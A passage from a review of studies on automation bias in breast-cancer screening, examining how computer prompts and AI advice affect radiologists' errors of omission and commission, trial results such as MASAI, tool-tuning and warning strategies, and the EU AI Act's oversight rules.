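These amount to about 32 extra recalls in 1,977 readings and about 13 lost recalls in 89. CAD did poorly on the harder cancers. One table in the manuscript shows that it correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. Those figures add up to 41, but the manuscript's other tables give 45 correctly prompted cancers, and the 2005 data support 45. Even if the four cancers missing from the count were all harder ones, CAD would still have done much worse on the harder cancers than on the easier ones.

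### How far to trust the loss among the best readers

The claim that CAD hindered the most skilled readers is the most striking result of the re-analyses, but also the least secure. It rests on only six readers, and the researchers set the cutoff at 0.65 because the plot showed harm above it. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the analyst chose the groups before seeing the results, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points. Povyakalo and colleagues described their method as exploratory. They saw the same pattern with other kinds of regression, which makes it less likely that a badly chosen formula produced the result. But they used the same decisions each time, so the pattern could still be due to chance.

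A further check depended less on the chosen cut-offs because it separated interval from screen-detected cancers without using the plot, although the plot had still influenced the choice of the six readers. On the trial's 20 interval cancers, these readers' sensitivity fell by 12 percentage points with CAD (1 to 22).

That choice creates another problem, known as regression to the mean. A reader's score reflects luck as well as skill, and some of the six highest scores were probably lucky. Those six readers would probably score lower on another reading, with or without CAD. Because the group ranked readers by their unaided scores, any such fall would look like harm from CAD.

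Povyakalo and colleagues replied that discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). If the two were unrelated, choosing readers with high ability would not also select those who had been lucky with the cancers. But a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is weak evidence that no correlation exists, and sensitivity is one of the ability score's two components. Without CAD, the six readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other 44. With CAD they recalled about 26%. If their unaided advantage had been pure luck, their expected recall would have fallen to about 29%, a drop of 11 points. Regression to the mean could therefore explain up to about three-quarters of the loss, though less if some of the advantage was real skill.

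The 2008 paper had dealt with this problem more directly. In a similar regression on individual features, Alberdi and colleagues calculated each reader's ability from all the reader's decisions, with and without CAD. A lucky reading in either condition would raise a reader's score, so the ranking did not favour either one. They still found a significant loss among the most effective 10% to 20% of readers, on features that about half of all readers had misjudged. This evidence comes from the same 50 people and the same films, so it is not a replication, but it makes regression to the mean less likely to be the whole explanation.

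It also complicates the account of why skilled readers did worse. CAD had correctly prompted every feature in that regression, so missing prompts cannot have caused the loss. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that prompts might distract good readers, or that the many false prompts might have led them to distrust prompts in general. The 2013 analysis did not settle the matter, because Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect in either set when they repeated their check separately on correctly prompted cancers and on the rest. The loss among the best readers may therefore be real but not due to over-reliance on CAD.

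Taylor's team had looked for such a difference and reported no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The two results are compatible, because if the six readers lost about 13 recalls on the harder cancers and did equally well on the others, their sensitivity across all 60 cancers would have fallen by less than four points, a drop that could easily go undetected in a comparison of overall scores. Unlike Taylor's analysis, though, the re-analysis relied on a small group of readers and a small group of cancers chosen after the results were known, and a difference that appears only after such a choice needs confirmation from new data.

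Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2008 that CAD might be inadvisable for certain readers. A clinic would have to identify those readers before acting on this, and the trial cannot show whether a cut-off of 0.65 would correctly identify them elsewhere. A proper test would fix the cut-offs in advance, rank a new group of readers on one set of films, and measure CAD's effect on their performance with a second set.

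## Later tests, from prompting tools to AI, and the lessons for human oversight (2001–2026)

The City group had studied one product and a few dozen British readers. Other researchers studied similar questions with other readers and tools, and researchers took up the subject again in the 2020s as screening services began to use AI.

### Other studies of prompting software

In work published in 2001 and 2004, Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of prompts. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. Alberdi and colleagues report in their handbook chapter that the radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate. Because the same radiologists used both the better and the worse prompts, differences between readers cannot explain the result,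 as they could have in the City group's two experiments.

Taplin and colleagues (2006) had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with and without CAD. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that it prompted and fewer of those it missed. The City group found the same pattern when it re-analysed readers' marks on individual areas.

Both studies tested errors of omission. In everyday American practice, Fenton and colleagues (2007) found a problem closer to errors of commission. They reviewed screening results for more than 200,000 women at 43 centres over four years. With CAD, recalls and biopsies rose and specificity fell, without a corresponding rise in sensitivity.

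The most favourable result came from a British trial of 31,057 women, published by Gilbert and colleagues in 2008. Two readers without CAD found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9%, against 3.4%). This suggested that CAD could replace a second reader, which the HTA trial had failed to show. But the trial compared CAD with a second human, so it did not show whether missing prompts had misled the reader who used CAD.

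Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 625,000 American digital mammograms read with or without CAD. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations in both groups. Among radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it. The study did not assign mammograms to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

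### Wrong advice from AI

Current AI tools learn from large collections of mammograms. Many give an area a suspicion score or suggest a category for the whole examination, so readers can follow a wrong diagnosis as well as a wrong cue.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

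When the suggestions were correct, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of films correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half the films. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger.

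These were errors of commission, but the size of the effect does not apply to clinics. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong on 30% of the 40 films. Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology news site, noted that the experiment included no reading without AI. The gaps of 37 to 60 points therefore measure the difference between reading with good advice and reading with bad advice, and part of each gap may come from the good advice helping readers.

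AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the algorithm. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. When readers saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they made their own judgement first, they changed from a correct answer to the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

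The second figure is the clearer evidence of harm because it covers readers who gave up a correct answer, whereas those who agreed with wrong advice seen at the outset might have made the same mistake alone. With heatmaps, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. However, the heatmap readings came last, so readers may have grown warier of the AI or more familiar with the films. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand but not the algorithm that produced the heatmaps, so readers may have noticed that the two didn't match. A genuine AI error might come with a heatmap that supports it.

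### Cancers that AI fails to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of errors of omission. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose cases so that the tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal cases. The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

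The fall resembles the one in the City group's experiments, and this time the same people read the films with and without AI. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because the researchers chose these cancers because the AI had failed on them, not because the readers had found them. But every reader worked unaided first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of reading the films a second time.

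The normal cases suggest that something besides missing marks affected readers' decisions. On films with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women even though the AI had marked something suspicious. They may have become less willing to recall anyone. If so, signal detection theory implies that a change large enough to produce this rise in specificity would also lower sensitivity, very roughly from 71% to about 51%, which is more than half of the observed fall. The AI could still have caused this change by raising readers' threshold for recall, an effect the City group had described.

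The scores may also have reassured readers, since a low score can discourage recall even though it appears as a warning. The tool marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal film with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a false finding on this film without AI, but only two did with it.

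AI also changes where readers look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers called this a more efficient search. That is true when the AI marks the right place, but it leaves less time to find a cancer the AI has missed.

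Readers do not always defer to AI, however. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women in which AI acted as a third reader, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, according to the trade publication DOTmed. In another experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person, though they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. People may therefore discount an AI's warnings and still be reassured when it gives none.

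### What large screening trials leave open

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve screening as a whole. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and also supported detection.

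The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI.

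Large studies outside trials have had similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screens when Denmark's programme adopted AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were almost the same.

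These results matter most to a health service deciding whether to adopt AI, but they do not show whether readers miss more of the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose a tool fails to mark 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers drops from 71% to 39%, as it did for Taib's readers. Overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 percentage points. A gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset that loss, and a larger gain would raise overall sensitivity.

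In MASAI, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference of 11 could mean that AI-supported screening caught 11 more cancers and missed none that screening without AI would have caught, or that it caught 40 more and missed 29. The trial's design is another possible cause of misses, because a woman whose cancer the AI rates as low risk may have one reader instead of two, and that reader may take the assignment to single reading as a sign that the film is normal.

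Researchers could investigate this by running the AI on the control group's films afterwards. They could then take the cancers that the AI rated as low risk and compare how many the readers found in each group. Even a trial of this size might include few such cancers, which is one reason to study the question in reader studies made up of difficult cases.

### Tuning the tool and pairing the readers

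The City group's main design advice, which followed from its reliability model, was to make the tool best at detecting the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy does not improve. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues explain that designers can choose how readily a tool marks different kinds of feature. Designers could raise its sensitivity where readers are weak and lower it where readers are strong, which might also reduce the total number of false prompts. They also suggest that designers might tune the tool for each reader.

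Later evidence makes this look more feasible than it did with the ImageChecker, which tended to miss the cancers that readers also missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms, found that the AI detected a quarter of interval cancers. Because the software ran alone, the result shows that AI can add something to human reading but does not show that readers would act on what it finds.

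Taib's team recommended that manufacturers reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because reading time rose from 25 seconds on films with no marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more. Lowering the threshold for every kind of feature would catch more cancers but add marks. The City group's selective tuning might catch more cancers without adding marks.

In *Automation Bias* (2017), a City doctoral thesis supervised by Strigini and Ayton, Gadala used a spell checker to test the idea of individual settings. Better spellers did best with a sensitive setting on easy passages and a more selective one on difficult passages. The weakest spellers did best with the selective setting on easy passages. Gadala's simple model of users had predicted these three results but wrongly predicted which setting would suit weaker spellers on difficult passages. The experiment supports adjustable tools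 but suggests that designers would need to test the settings on real users.

Gadala also applied the idea of diversity to pairs of human readers, using data from the HTA trial. Simulated pairs with complementary abilities had higher sensitivity than random pairs, with no significant loss of specificity. Part of the gain is arithmetic. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers and two others each miss 30%, all independently, and a clinic recalls any woman whom either reader in a pair would recall. Pairing readers of equal ability gives miss rates of 1% and 9%, an average of 5%, while mixed pairs miss 3%. The simulation combined decisions mechanically, so it could not show how real readers would influence each other.

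### Judging first

The group also suggested having readers mark everything they intend to consider before they see the prompts. This makes it harder to skip the search or drop a finding without anyone noticing. But Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009 that a remedy for one cause may not address another. A reader who expects prompts may already have raised their threshold for recall before recording that first judgement, and the extra step could add to time pressure.

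Gadala tested this with ophthalmologists and optometrists deciding whether to treat patients at risk of glaucoma. A calculator estimated each patient's chance of developing the disease within five years. Some clinicians saw the estimate with the case. Others decided before seeing it, and only some of them knew it was coming. Gadala found evidence that expecting advice changed clinicians' decisions before they saw it, as the raised-threshold explanation predicts. The timing of the advice made no significant difference to their decisions.

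Pesapane's readers were also misled about as often when they made their own judgement first as when they saw the AI's advice first. In laboratory searches by people without medical training, however, showing prompts after an initial look reduced misses. Judging first may therefore do more to keep people from overlooking things than to keep wrong advice from swaying their decisions.

Gadala's result also affects how researchers should measure harm. Many experiments compare a person's decisions before and after advice, but the first decision is not truly unaided if the person knows that advice will follow. Gadala recommended a separate control group that receives no advice.

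### Warnings, training and planted errors

The City group doubted that experience alone would teach readers when to distrust a tool. Readers learn through use that it makes mistakes, but also that it is usually right. They most easily recognise its failures on cancers they can see for themselves, where they need its help least. Taib's readers were experienced in mammography but, as Hall notes, had limited exposure to AI, so their results do not show whether long use of a tool makes readers safer or more dependent.

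A missing prompt is evidence that a film is normal, so the group proposed teaching readers a rule that would give it roughly the right weight. They recognised that teaching readers to ignore missing prompts would be easier, but were unsure whether readers could do even that, because their reaction to a missing prompt may be involuntary.

Three laboratory experiments in 2023 tested whether warnings help. Each used about 40 people without medical training, who searched for cancers that the experimenters had inserted into normal mammograms. A mild warning that prompts could lead to misses had no effect. In the second experiment, one group read that the prompts were often wrong and should be ignored, while the other read that they were accurate and helpful. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place, raised fewer false alarms, and did no worse when the prompt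 was right.

The warning made no significant difference to the detection of cancers on films without any prompt, and missing these cancers was the failure that had worried the City group most. In the third experiment, a tenth of the films showed cancer instead of half, and the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Cancer is far rarer than that in screening, so warnings may do little there to prevent the misses that concerned the City group.

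The group proposed planting fictitious cases with wrong CAD output in readers' normal work, rarely but often enough to remind them how the tool fails. They compared showing such cases in training to flight simulators, where mechanical failures are unrealistically common. They expected planting them in live work to be more effective but also more controversial. None of the AI experiments above tested this. In an editorial on Taib's study reported by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that hospitals regularly test their AI on a separate set of local cases, since an update to the AI or the X-ray machine could change the AI's accuracy. The need for such checks appeared in the study of Google's AI, where researchers had to recalibrate its threshold when they moved from stored films to live clinics. Regular testing would catch a change like this, and planted cases would show whether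 readers noticed it.

### Who bears the risk

The City group urged researchers to report effects separately for different kinds of case and reader, ideally defined by features that a clinic can measure before it adopts the tool. Taib's study separates cases by whether the AI was right, and Dratsch's separates readers by experience. Both found large effects that an overall average would have hidden or diluted.

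Alberdi and colleagues also warned that a tool could lower the average patient's risk while raising it for people of a particular age or ethnic group. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. MASAI's improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, and the study of Google's AI found no systematic demographic disparities. But the women most exposed to errors of omission are those whose cancers the AI tends to miss, and they may not belong to any one demographic group. To find them, researchers would have to break down readers' results by the AI's output.

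### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or override its output. These rules generally cover AI for reading mammograms because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

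Awareness and the power to override are better suited to errors of commission, where a reader can examine a wrong suggestion and reject it. A reader who sees no mark has no suggestion to question, and one whose threshold has risen may not realise it. The City group's advice would add to the Act's approach by changing which cancers the tool marks and measuring how readers perform when it fails.
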